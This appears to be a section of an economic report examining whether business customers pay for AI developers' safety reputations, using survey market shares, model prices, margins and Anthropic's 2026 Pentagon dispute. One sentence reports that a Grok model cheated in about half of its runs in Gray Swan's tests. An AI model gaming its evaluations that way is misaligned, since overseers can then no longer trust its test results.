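### What buyers mean by safety

Most of these answers concern the customer's own data. Futurum's respondents chose data handling, Wang's mentioned data security and Fu's blamed security and compliance. A buyer who chose "security and safety" for Menlo may have been thinking of leaked records, offensive chatbot replies or help with making a biological weapon. None of the four publishers reports a criterion specifically about harm to third parties. This fits the view that buyers pay only for dependability, but it is weak evidence because respondents can't choose an option that a survey doesn't include.

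Buyers may also be using security only to screen suppliers, as banks and hospitals do. If all five bidders for a hospital's contract encrypt patients' records, its purchasing manager can truthfully say that security comes first and then choose the bidder whose model summarises records best. Fu and colleagues' finding seems to reflect this kind of screening, since they asked what had stopped a product rather than why one product had beaten another.

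These surveys probably exaggerate concern about safety, because an executive can tell a pollster that safety matters without giving up a better model for it. Purchases do involve that choice, so they should be better evidence if someone can count them accurately.

### Why the market-share figures disagree

Anthropic is the clear leader of the enterprise market in some published figures and a distant third in others. Much of the difference comes from what each publisher counts. Adoption share is the percentage of firms that pay a developer anything, while spending share is the percentage of all the money spent that goes to that developer.

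Ramp measures adoption from card and invoice payments by its own customers, more than 85,000 US businesses according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). Its lead economist, Kharazian, publishes the results, most recently for October 2026 in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). To estimate spending, Tully and colleagues at Menlo asked respondents how much of their AI work each model did, weighted the answers by the size of each application and checked the result against published revenue where they could. For the 2026 edition, the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US decision-makers between September 8 and 26, according to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026).

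Fu and colleagues asked companies to name their primary AI vendor, and Marshall's VentureBeat survey asked respondents for their primary platform for building agents. Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026) asked 100 technology leaders to rank the models they used most. The table compares these measures.

| Source and date of data | Who took part | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
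|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | Share of spending on model access | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Nearly 400 US decision-makers | Share of spending on model access | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues, published January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Share of spending on models | – | About 56% | – |
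| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses that use Ramp | Firms that pay anything | 44.8% | 40.6% | – |
| Battery Ventures, early 2026 | 100 technology leaders | Firms that rank it in their top three | 75% | 58% | – |
| Fu and colleagues, published August 2026 | 150 senior decision-makers | Primary AI vendor | 22% | 15% | 8% |
| Marshall, August 2026 | 162 organisations | Primary agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |

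The sharpest conflict is between Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz, whose figures are only about two months apart. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue and left out AI coding startups. Menlo's estimate gave weight to both startups' and large enterprises' applications. Companies that sell coding tools buy enormous numbers of tokens, many of them from Claude, so excluding these companies removes some of Anthropic's best customers. Large companies had also adopted OpenAI's models early. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 78% used OpenAI in their working systems and 44% used Anthropic.

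Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz owns one in OpenAI, and each firm's figures put the company it invested in first. A reasonable decision about whether to count startups can change the result a lot, so neither firm needed to falsify anything. Wang and colleagues disclose Andreessen Horowitz's stake, say they checked their results against outside data, and report that Anthropic had gained the most of any leading developer since May 2025. According to The Decoder, their respondents still expected OpenAI to take 53% of spending in 2026 and Anthropic 18%. Menlo's latest estimate for Anthropic is three times as high. The gap may reflect a change in the market as much as a difference in method, since Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

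Ramp's measure counts every customer equally, so it is a very poor guide to spending. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Suppose that one firm spends $396 on AI and 99 others spend $1 each, so that the big firm accounts for 80% of the total. If one developer sells to the big firm and 20 small ones, and a competitor sells to the other 79, the competitor's adoption share is nearly four times as high (79% against 21%), but it receives only 16% of the spending.

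Menlo's spending totals depend on a few big spenders too. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the average enterprise in its survey spent about 2.5 times as much on AI as it had planned, but the median enterprise spent only 1.2 times as much. Menlo's respondents together control more than $4 billion of AI spending. If safety did attract customers, a few large, cautious companies could therefore matter more than thousands of small ones.

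Ramp's customers are also not typical of US businesses. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) says that 50.4% of them paid for AI in March 2026, compared with a government estimate of 18.9% for US businesses. Marshall points out that Ramp's figures leave out large enterprises that manage their spending through other companies. Ramp also sells a tool for managing token costs, so it has some commercial interest in making companies worry about their AI bills.

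VentureBeat's 11% is the figure least favourable to Anthropic, but it measures where companies coordinate their agents, and a company can run Claude on a platform that belongs to Google or Microsoft. The ranking also shifted as the sample changed, with Microsoft leading in April–May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Respondents volunteered, and the August group was skewed towards medium-sized companies outside technology. Anthropic did better when VentureBeat asked about plans. Of the 121 organisations that named platforms they were considering for the next year, 36 named Anthropic, while only 45 in the whole survey already used it.

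The Madrona survey is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In it, 48% of respondents named Microsoft as their primary vendor, but Microsoft sells access to other developers' models, so many of those respondents may have been using OpenAI's models or Claude.

Based on these figures, Anthropic very likely has the largest share of what US businesses spend on direct access to models. It is much less clear which developer leads among the world's largest companies.

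### How the competitors fare

Safety reputation does not seem to explain recent changes in Google's and OpenAI's market shares. Google makes safety commitments of its own and has sold software to large companies for years, but Menlo estimates that its share of spending on model access fell from 21% to 9% between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%. Concern about safety would explain this only if buyers had come to see Google as much less careful than OpenAI, and none of the surveys suggests that they had. Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They found Gemini strong in most kinds of work but weak in programming, which Menlo estimates is now the largest market for AI applications, at $34 billion a year.

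Google's share of business customers is also uncertain. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that only 4.5% of Ramp's businesses paid Google for AI in January 2026, but in Madrona's survey, 45% of companies were paying customers. Some of the gap probably arises because companies often buy Gemini as part of a larger Google contract, which makes the purchase hard to identify from payment records.

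SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models, is a harder case for the safety argument. Its share of Ramp's businesses reached 6.3% in October, and Kharazian describes it as the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. He credits its coding product, a popular consumer agent and its supply of computing power. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests, but Gray Swan published those results in December, so buyers in October could not have read them. SpaceXAI has about a seventh as many customers as Anthropic on this measure. We would expect a late entrant to be small even if buyers trusted it, though a supporter of the Amodeis could attribute the gap to distrust.

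Companies' use of Chinese models is the best test of what kind of safety buyers have in mind. In mid-2025, Menlo attributed the limited use of open models to their weaker performance, the difficulty of running them and companies' reluctance to send data to Chinese developers' servers. Late that year, Tully and colleagues estimated that Chinese open models accounted for 1% of enterprises' use. By September 2026, open models of all kinds handled 19% of US enterprises' tokens, and Chinese models received 89% of the money spent on open models, more than half of it going to Moonshot's Kimi.

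Because these models are so cheap, their share of spending is far smaller than their share of use. Menlo puts the average price of a million tokens at 13 cents for open models and 70 cents for closed ones. A company that sends 19 million tokens to open models and 81 million to closed ones would pay about $2.50 for the first and $57 for the second. Open models would then account for 19% of use but 4% of spending, as Menlo reports. Chinese models' share of all spending was therefore only about 3.6%.

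On OpenRouter, where customers tend to be younger software companies, Chinese models handled a record 58% of American firms' tokens by mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). The change was slower among Ramp's business customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* notes that companies buying AI for the first time still chose American developers, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds no visible customer losses at OpenAI or Anthropic.

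An American company can run an open-weight Chinese model on American servers. This removes the worry about sending data to China, but it doesn't change how carefully the developer trained and tested the model. If buyers had avoided Chinese models because they thought the developers were careless, moving the models to American servers should not have reassured them. The growing use of these models suggests that buyers cared more about their data, or that falling prices and improving quality outweighed their worries. Either explanation is some evidence against the claim that customers pay for protecting outsiders.

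Model quality doesn't explain everything either. Ramp considered Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model in July 2026, yet it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp attributes this to the price, which was about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But customers were also complaining about Fable's safeguards and data rules at the time, and Ramp's data can't separate the two causes. With only half a dozen important developers, it is easy to find an explanation that fits all their market shares. The comparison can therefore count against a simple version of the safety argument, but it doesn't show what caused the differences.

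### What would show that safety decided a purchase

Even if Menlo's and Ramp's figures measured market share perfectly, they would not show why customers chose Claude. Anthropic has a reputation for safety, but it also makes excellent coding models and sells them through all three of the largest cloud companies, and any of these could have drawn a customer.

Causation can also run the other way, because people who like a product may come to trust the company that makes it. If a pollster then asks why they bought the product, they may cite that trust even though it developed after the purchase. This could be true of Anthropic's customers, who gave it a satisfaction score of 8.4 in Madrona's survey, compared with 7.6 for Microsoft and 7.5 for OpenAI. VentureBeat's argument that safety won Anthropic its customers has this weakness, since it combines Menlo's 40% with praise from companies that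 were already using Claude.

Comparing kinds of work gives a better clue, because Anthropic's reputation is the same in all of them. A customer-service chatbot can embarrass its owner in public, so a cautious supplier should be worth more there than in programming. But Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, while OpenAI dominated customer support, general chatbots and searching a company's own documents. They note that the uses OpenAI dominated were the first that companies adopted, when it had few competitors. Some companies may have stayed with OpenAI out of habit, which would hide a preference for a safer supplier.

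New contracts would be a cleaner test, and companies are now signing many of them. Of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, Kharazian found that customer-service teams' share rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, though engineering teams still accounted for 72%. If companies value caution when a model talks to the public, Anthropic should do better with customer-service teams than with engineers. But Kharazian thinks cheaper and faster models suit this work well, which would favour other suppliers, so a fair comparison would have to allow for price.

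Records of lost bids would be more direct evidence. Large buyers often score suppliers on weighted criteria. Suppose capability counts for 50%, price for 25%, data security for 15% and care for outsiders for 10%. Supplier A scores 8, 7, 9 and 9 out of 10, and supplier B scores 9, 7, 9 and 3. A wins by 8.0 to 7.9. If both had received the same score for care, B would have won by half a point, so care for outsiders decided this contract. Researchers could count how often this happens across several hundred contracts. They would also need to know which suppliers the buyer had ruled out before scoring began, because an unsafe supplier may never be scored. Even then, some buyers adjust the scores to justify a choice they have already made.

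A choice experiment with imaginary suppliers would avoid this problem. Researchers would show purchasing staff two suppliers at a time and ask which they would choose. The researchers would randomly assign each supplier's price, benchmark results, data terms and safety record, so the more careful supplier would be no more likely to have the better coding model. Some suppliers would have leaked customers' files, and others would have released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a weapon. Comparing how staff reacted to these two failings would separate their concern for dependability from their concern for outsiders, which Menlo's 2024 question could not do. The staff would not be spending real money or living with a worse model, so they would probably exaggerate how much they cared about outsiders. A finding that they ignored the missing weapons tests would therefore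 be more convincing than a finding that they objected to them.

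## Whether Anthropic charges more for comparable models

If the Amodeis' view is right, customers will pay more for Claude than for an equally good model. Developers publish their prices, so this prediction is easier to check than most claims about why customers buy.

### What the leading models cost

Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same price per token for their best generally available models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Anthropic's model at $8 per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and $40 per million tokens of output, the text the model produces. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) reports the same prices for OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra.

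The two models are also about equally capable. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Epoch AI (2026) then reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. Anthropic's list price therefore includes no premium in the closest match available.

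A second index, version 5 of the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), covers more of the cheaper models. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The table lists its scores with list prices from early December 2026. The Google prices come from *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026), and the price of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, comes from *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026).

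| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $40.00 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $40.00 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $20.00 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4.00 | $20.00 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | $4.00 | $20.00 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $10.00 | 55 |
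| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | $1.40 | $4.40 | 46 or less |

Below the top tier, whether Anthropic charges more depends on the competitor. Opus 5.5 costs the same as Carbon and scores one point lower. It costs twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores three points lower than Opus 5.5 and has a successor at the same price. Artificial Analysis found Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon slightly more capable than Carbon. Neon costs $3 and $15, so Opus 5.5 costs a third more than a Google model that scores a little higher.

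Google opened Carbon to paying developers on November 10 at $2 and $10, half the price of Opus. Both rates were due to double on December 1, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. Customers who stayed with Opus for those three weeks may simply have seen no point in rebuilding their software for a temporary discount.

All of these are asking prices, so a premium or discount in the contracts that large customers negotiate would not appear in the table.

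### What a finished task costs

Two models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts to use, because one may need far more tokens to do the same job. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Fable 5.1 in September, when both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. They tied on the version of the Intelligence Index used at the time, but Astra cost about 40% as much per task. They also tied on an index of coding agents, where Astra cost about 60% as much and used fewer tokens than any other agent.

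A company that chose Fable for such work paid 2.5 times as much for the same score, or about 1.7 times as much for coding. This is the best evidence in the price data that some customers pay extra for Claude. How many did so is less clear. According to Tunguz, an investor who cites Ramp's data, the previous Fable model made up 11% of spending on Anthropic's models a month after its launch, so most of the spending went to cheaper versions of Claude.

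Customers may also have had good reasons to pay more. Franzen points out that the cost per task leaves out what a buyer spends on retries and human corrections. If a task costs $3.00 on Fable and $1.20 on Astra, Fable is still cheaper overall when it saves a $60-an-hour employee more than 1.8 minutes of checking. A customer who chose Fable for that reason would be paying for measurable dependability, not reputation.

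Claude was expensive by this measure before Astra existed. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 4.8 at $1.78 per task, more than any other model then available, although it scored only one point higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5, which was temporarily unavailable, cost $3.25. Open-weight models can be far cheaper. Willison describes a chart on which one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 3 cents per task, while the models that beat it cost between 40 cents and $3.

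At its maximum effort setting, which lets it reason for longest, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, the most of 73 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. This figure can't be compared with the June costs because it comes from the new version of the index. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens during the tests, nearly four times the median. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judged the model worthwhile only at high effort, so customers can't avoid the expense just by turning the setting down.

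A high cost per task does not necessarily mean a high profit. A model that writes four times as many tokens also needs more computing power, so much of what the customer pays covers the cost of running it. If Fable's customers pay 2.5 times as much because Fable does 2.5 times as much computation, Anthropic earns little extra profit that it would fear losing.

### Separating the brand from the model

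Comparing models two at a time makes it easy to choose the pair that suits an argument. Economists would instead use a regression, a method that estimates how price varies with several features at once. A suitable equation is

log(price) = a + b × capability + c × log(speed) + d × Anthropic + error.

"Anthropic" equals 1 for Claude models and 0 for the rest. The number b measures how much price rises with each point of capability, c does the same for speed, and d is the remaining difference between Anthropic's prices and other developers'. These differences are proportional because the equation uses the logarithm of price. If d were 0.10, Anthropic would be charging about 10.5% more than other developers for a model of the same capability and speed.

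Price comparisons should account for speed because customers pay a lot for it. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a fast mode at double the standard price.

Six models with known prices and version 5 scores are enough for a toy example that leaves out speed: Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Carbon, Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Output costs five times as much as input for all six, so using either price gives the same percentages. In the best fit, prices rise by about 6% per point of capability, and Anthropic charges 8% less than its competitors for the same score. If GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57 and cost $10 for input and $50 for output, is left out, Anthropic instead charges 42% more.

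An estimate that changes by 50 percentage points when one model is dropped is of little use. A reliable estimate would need dozens of models and several years of prices, and cost per task would be a better measure than price per token. Even then, d would include the effect of everything that Anthropic's models share and the equation leaves out.

Coding strength is one such thing. In results that Anthropic published, Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on FrontierCode, a test of realistic programming tasks, and Carbon scored 41.1%. On a test of business workflows, Carbon scored 53.9% and Opus 42.5%. A programmer might reasonably pay more for Opus even though the two models are almost level overall, and a regression that controlled only for overall capability would attribute the extra price to Anthropic's name. Controlling for the coding score as well would help only to the extent that the test resembles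 the programmer's own work.

Scarce computing power could also raise d. A developer that can't serve everyone who wants its model has a reason to keep the price high until demand fits its capacity, whatever buyers think of its safety. Customers who have tuned their software to Claude will also tolerate a somewhat higher price before they leave, which would raise d too. Subsidies push d down. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argued in June that developers were still partly subsidising the use of AI, and a developer that sells cheaply to gain customers could show no premium despite an excellent reputation.

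Comparing more models would not isolate the effect of Anthropic's safety reputation on its prices, because at any given time all its models share that reputation, along with the same cloud partners and computing shortage. Researchers could isolate that effect only if the reputation changed while the models stayed the same, or if some buyers knew about the reputation and others didn't.

### How Anthropic's prices have changed

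Anthropic has usually changed its prices by releasing a new model at a different price. In November 2025 it introduced Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, a third of the price of its previous Opus model. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), Anthropic's official price list for August 31, lists the next four versions, up to Opus 5, at the same price. The price of the medium-sized Sonnet models fell from $3 and $15 to $2 and $10 with Sonnet 5. In June 2026 Anthropic added a more expensive tier with Fable 5, at $10 and $50, which it described as less than half the price of Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release.

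The September 2026 cut was narrower than some headlines suggested. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced its "cache read" rate from $1.00 to 25 cents per million tokens and left its main prices unchanged. This lower rate applies to text stored from an earlier request, such as the text an AI agent sends to the model repeatedly during a long task. A request with 100,000 stored tokens, 5,000 new ones and a reply of 2,000 would have cost 25 cents before the change and 17.5 cents afterwards, a saving of 30%. Park (2026), in *Anthropic’s September 1 Triple Release Is a $2 Trillion IPO Playbook*, relays Anthropic's own estimate that the saving is about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for agents.

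Those savings assume that the customer uses the same number of tokens as before. *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes Artificial Analysis as saying that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 at maximum effort, despite the price cut. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, describes a larger increase with Fable 5.2, whose cost per task at maximum effort roughly doubled even though the price per token fell by 20%.

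Competitors' releases explain some of the price changes better than others. Anthropic made its September cut two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it can't have been responding to sales lost to that model, though it may have known the release was coming. The evidence is stronger for small models. On September 22 OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents and 50 cents, half the price of its predecessor, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Anthropic's cheapest model had cost $1 and $5 at the end of August. By November Anthropic was selling Haiku 5.5 at the same price as Luna for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a 90% cut that is hard to explain without competition from OpenAI.

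Anthropic was also sometimes the first to charge less. Sonnet 5 cost $2 and $10 when OpenAI was charging $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI then priced Sol's successor the same as Sonnet 5. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut its top price to $8 and $40 on November 9. OpenAI matched that price eight days later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) notes that OpenAI tightened its cybersecurity safeguards at the same time, so customers got stricter safeguards at a lower price.

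Developers that repeatedly set the same round prices are probably watching one another closely. If buyers would pay 10% more for a safer supplier, Anthropic could have left Fable 5.2 at $8.80 after OpenAI's cut and kept its customers. But it might prefer to match OpenAI's price and win more customers. Buyers' preference for safety would then raise Anthropic's market share but not its prices, so equal prices are evidence against a price premium but don't rule out the Amodeis' broader claim.

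### Why a profit margin is not a safety premium

Anthropic's margins have improved. According to ChatGPT-6's analysis of the company's prospectus, published in *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), Anthropic's computing costs were more than twice its revenue in early 2025, but less than half of it in the second quarter of 2026. Its operating profit that quarter was $974 million, or 8% of revenue. It still made an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year, which means it lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter.

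Anthropic's computing bill fell as a share of revenue largely because revenue grew much faster than the bill, part of which is the cost of developing new models and doesn't rise with each sale. A bill of $4 billion is 200% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 billion and 40% for a company with sales of $10 billion, even if both charge the same price. Anthropic's prices per token were mostly level or falling over the period, so the lower ratio doesn't show that customers had begun to pay more for a company they trusted.

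For the third quarter, Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Adjusted margins exclude some expenses, and the amended prospectus showed an operating loss of $567 million, which Rijo links to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. Anthropic's unadjusted margin therefore fell from 8% in the second quarter to about −3% in the third. The value of its reputation for safety is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, so operating margin is a poor measure of it.

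A developer's margin depends on its costs as well as its prices, so margins can differ even when no developer earns a safety premium. If two developers both charge $8, and one spends $3 on computing while the other spends $5, their margins are about 63% and 38%. A developer could also earn a safety premium and still lose money, for example if it charged $8.80 when its competitor charged $8, but spent $9. Anthropic's margin counts towards its reputational bond, but we can't infer from it why customers were willing to pay.

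### Selling one model with and without a safety feature

The best way to find out what buyers would pay for safety is to change only a model's safety feature. Anthropic's price list allows two comparisons that are close to this.

One is the charge for keeping data in a particular country or region. Anthropic adds 10% to the price of its recent models if the customer wants all processing done in the United States. On Amazon's cloud, Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens if Amazon may process the request anywhere, $5.50 if it must stay within a region, and $6 on GovCloud, the part of the service built for US government work. The model is the same in each case, so the extra 10% or 20% pays for control over data or compliance with the rules that govern it.

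This surcharge fits the view that buyers pay for protection they benefit from themselves. But it may partly reflect the extra cost of reserving computers in one place, and a price list doesn't show how many customers pay it. Google adds the same 10% to the price of Argon when customers don't use its global service, so the surcharge isn't a reward for Anthropic's reputation.

The other case concerns safeguards that protect people other than the customer. Anthropic charges the same for Fable as for Mythos, the version with fewer of these safeguards. The equal prices are almost no evidence of what buyers would pay, because Anthropic chose them while restricting access to Mythos. If customers could choose freely between the two, a higher price for Fable would suggest that they valued the safeguards, while a higher price for Mythos would indicate how much the safeguards got in their way.

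A choice experiment with imaginary suppliers could provide the missing figure, because researchers would vary both the suppliers' prices and their safety records. Suppose purchasing managers split evenly between a supplier that charges $8 per million tokens and refuses outside safety tests, and an otherwise identical supplier that charges $9 and allows them. Outside testing is then worth about $1 per million tokens to the typical manager, or 12.5% of the lower price. A developer that allows testing could not simply add $1 to its price, however, because half of the managers would then choose the cheaper competitor.

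This figure would probably be too high, because the managers would not be spending real money. If they overstated the value of testing by 50%, its true value would be 67 cents. Researchers can reduce the exaggeration by telling participants that they will have to go through with one of their choices, picked at random. That is practical for a consumer's monthly subscription, but few companies would agree to buy millions of dollars' worth of AI on those terms.

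A cloud company that resells several developers' models could run a more realistic test. It could offer all its new customers the same models, vary the discounts, and show a random half of the customers an independent report on each developer's safety practices. If those who read the report needed a larger discount than the others to choose the less careful developer, the extra discount would be the safety premium in dollars. Coding strength, computing shortages and habit could not explain it, because they would be the same in both groups. Separate reports on data leaks and on help with weapons would show which kind of safety buyers were paying for.

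## How sales moved after Anthropic kept, loosened or failed its safety commitments

Several events of 2026 come close to an experiment on whether buyers reward a reputation for safety, because Anthropic's conduct repeatedly made news while its models stayed the same for weeks at a time. If buyers do reward it, Anthropic should have gained customers when it kept an expensive promise and lost some when it weakened or broke one.

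### Ramp's monthly record

Ramp publishes its adoption shares every month, so they show the timing of changes better than Menlo's surveys. The table gives the percentage of Ramp's business customers that paid each developer each month, alongside that month's main events.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | Change in points | OpenAI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% | – |
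| February | 24.4% | +4.9 | About 35.4% | Super Bowl advertisement; looser scaling policy; Trump's order against Anthropic |
| March | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% | Pentagon names Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April, old method | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | Outages and usage limits |
| April, new method | About 38.5% | – | About 39.6% | – |
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | Release of Opus 4.8 |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | Forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
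| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | Fable 5 returns; OpenAI's GPT-5.6; first break-in disclosures |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | District court rules for Anthropic |
| September | About 43.7% | About −0.1 | About 40.6% | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; last break-in disclosures; appeals court upholds the designation |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | Disclosure of the website incidents |

April has two rows because Ramp changed its method in June to capture more enterprise spending. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reports 41.0% for Anthropic in May, up 2.5 points, which implies 38.5% for April. A month earlier, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) reported 34.4% for April. OpenAI's April figure changed even more, by over seven points.

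Press accounts disagree about when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring because the method of measuring adoption changed. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) gives the date as April, while 董静 (2026), in *政府“禁令”反成“背书”？Anthropic企业订阅率升至41%，超过OpenAI*, gives it as May. Under the new method, OpenAI was still about a percentage point ahead in April. The correction to OpenAI's figure is larger than any monthly change in the table, so comparing the months before the change in method with those after it would mean little.

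### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to promise in writing not to use the model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused, according to 虎嗅网's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). Anthropic lost a contract that press reports valued at $200 million. At the end of February, Nolan reports, President Trump announced that every federal agency was to stop using Anthropic's products. In March the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep military contractors from using its products in their defence work.

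The courts have disagreed about the designation. A judge temporarily blocked it within weeks. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. But in September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

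The $200 million contract was worth only about five days' revenue at the pace Anthropic had reached in February. The full cost was larger, because Trump's order also closed off every other agency and the designation threatened sales to contractors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

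Consumers reacted fastest. Over the last weekend of February, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and many people deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. But Claude had already been rising in the store's rankings. On February 8, Anthropic spent about $10 million on Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to show advertising in ChatGPT, and 虎嗅网 reports that Claude then rose from 41st place into the top ten. The download figures therefore reflect both approval of Anthropic's stand and the effect of well-known advertisements on a different subject.

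Deleting an app also costs nothing. Usage-based fees from businesses made up about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so businesses' response matters more than app users'.

Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that Anthropic gained 6.3 percentage points in business adoption in March, and that businesses "shrugged it off" when the Pentagon designated the company a risk. In a sample of roughly 70,000 firms, that gain is about 4,400 additional customers. According to 董静, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told TechCrunch in June that the month of the designation had been Anthropic's best ever for business adoption, and that a model gets an enormous halo when someone singles it out as too dangerous to use.

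Kharazian is right about the month, but the figures are weak evidence for the halo. February's gain had also been a record, and Trump gave his order only at the end of that month. Anthropic's share grew by 25% in relative terms in both February and March. At February's growth rate, it would have reached 30.5% in March, close to the 30.6% it did reach.

daily.dev's *Anthropic's Claude claws its way towards the top of AI chart* (2026) credits part of February's gain to Anthropic's stand as well. That may be so, but the month also contained the Super Bowl, and the sales of Claude Code were growing rapidly. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) notes that by February Anthropic was already winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI.

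Anthropic's growth in March might still have been much weaker without the publicity, because growth normally slows as a company gets bigger. Anthropic's did in April, when its share rose by only 12%. Ramp's data can't rule this out, but they do show that few businesses dropped OpenAI in protest in March, since OpenAI's share fell by only about 0.2 points.

The pattern across industries gives the Amodeis' view mixed support. In March Anthropic led OpenAI in three sectors on Ramp: software and other information businesses (63% against 54%), finance (52% against 46%) and professional services (47% against 44%). We would expect cautious buyers in finance, but Anthropic's lead was widest in software, and OpenAI led in every other sector. Anthropic also led among venture-backed companies, by 66% to 59%. These companies adopt new technology earliest, and nobody has suggested that they worry most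 about safety.

Ramp's data is also poorly suited to measuring the damage, because a sample with many startups could miss military contractors, the firms with the most reason to drop Claude. The March figures do show that ordinary companies kept signing up despite a public dispute with the government over a promise that protected outsiders. This matters for the theory because a developer that expects to lose customers for keeping a promise has an extra reason to break it.

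Ramp says that in April Claude had frequent outages and usage limits, customers were increasingly dissatisfied with its answers, and switching to OpenAI's Codex would have cost very little. Customers should punish this kind of failure soonest because they notice it immediately, yet Anthropic's customer base didn't shrink. Anthropic gained 3.8 points, less than in March, so the outages may have put some buyers off.

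### The looser scaling policy

In the same week it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic loosened its best-known safety promise. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training or releasing a model if the safeguards required for its level of capability were not in place. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026.

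The new policy separates the precautions Anthropic will take regardless of what competitors do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outsiders. Readers can learn more about the company's precautions than before, but they can no longer count on it to stop development.

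The timing makes the commercial effect of either event almost impossible to isolate. If the policy revision had lowered Anthropic's adoption by one point in March and the Pentagon refusal had raised it by one, Ramp's figure would be the same as if neither had mattered. Ramp discusses the Pentagon in its commentary on March but does not mention the policy. The figures show only that new customers far outnumbered any who left over the revision.

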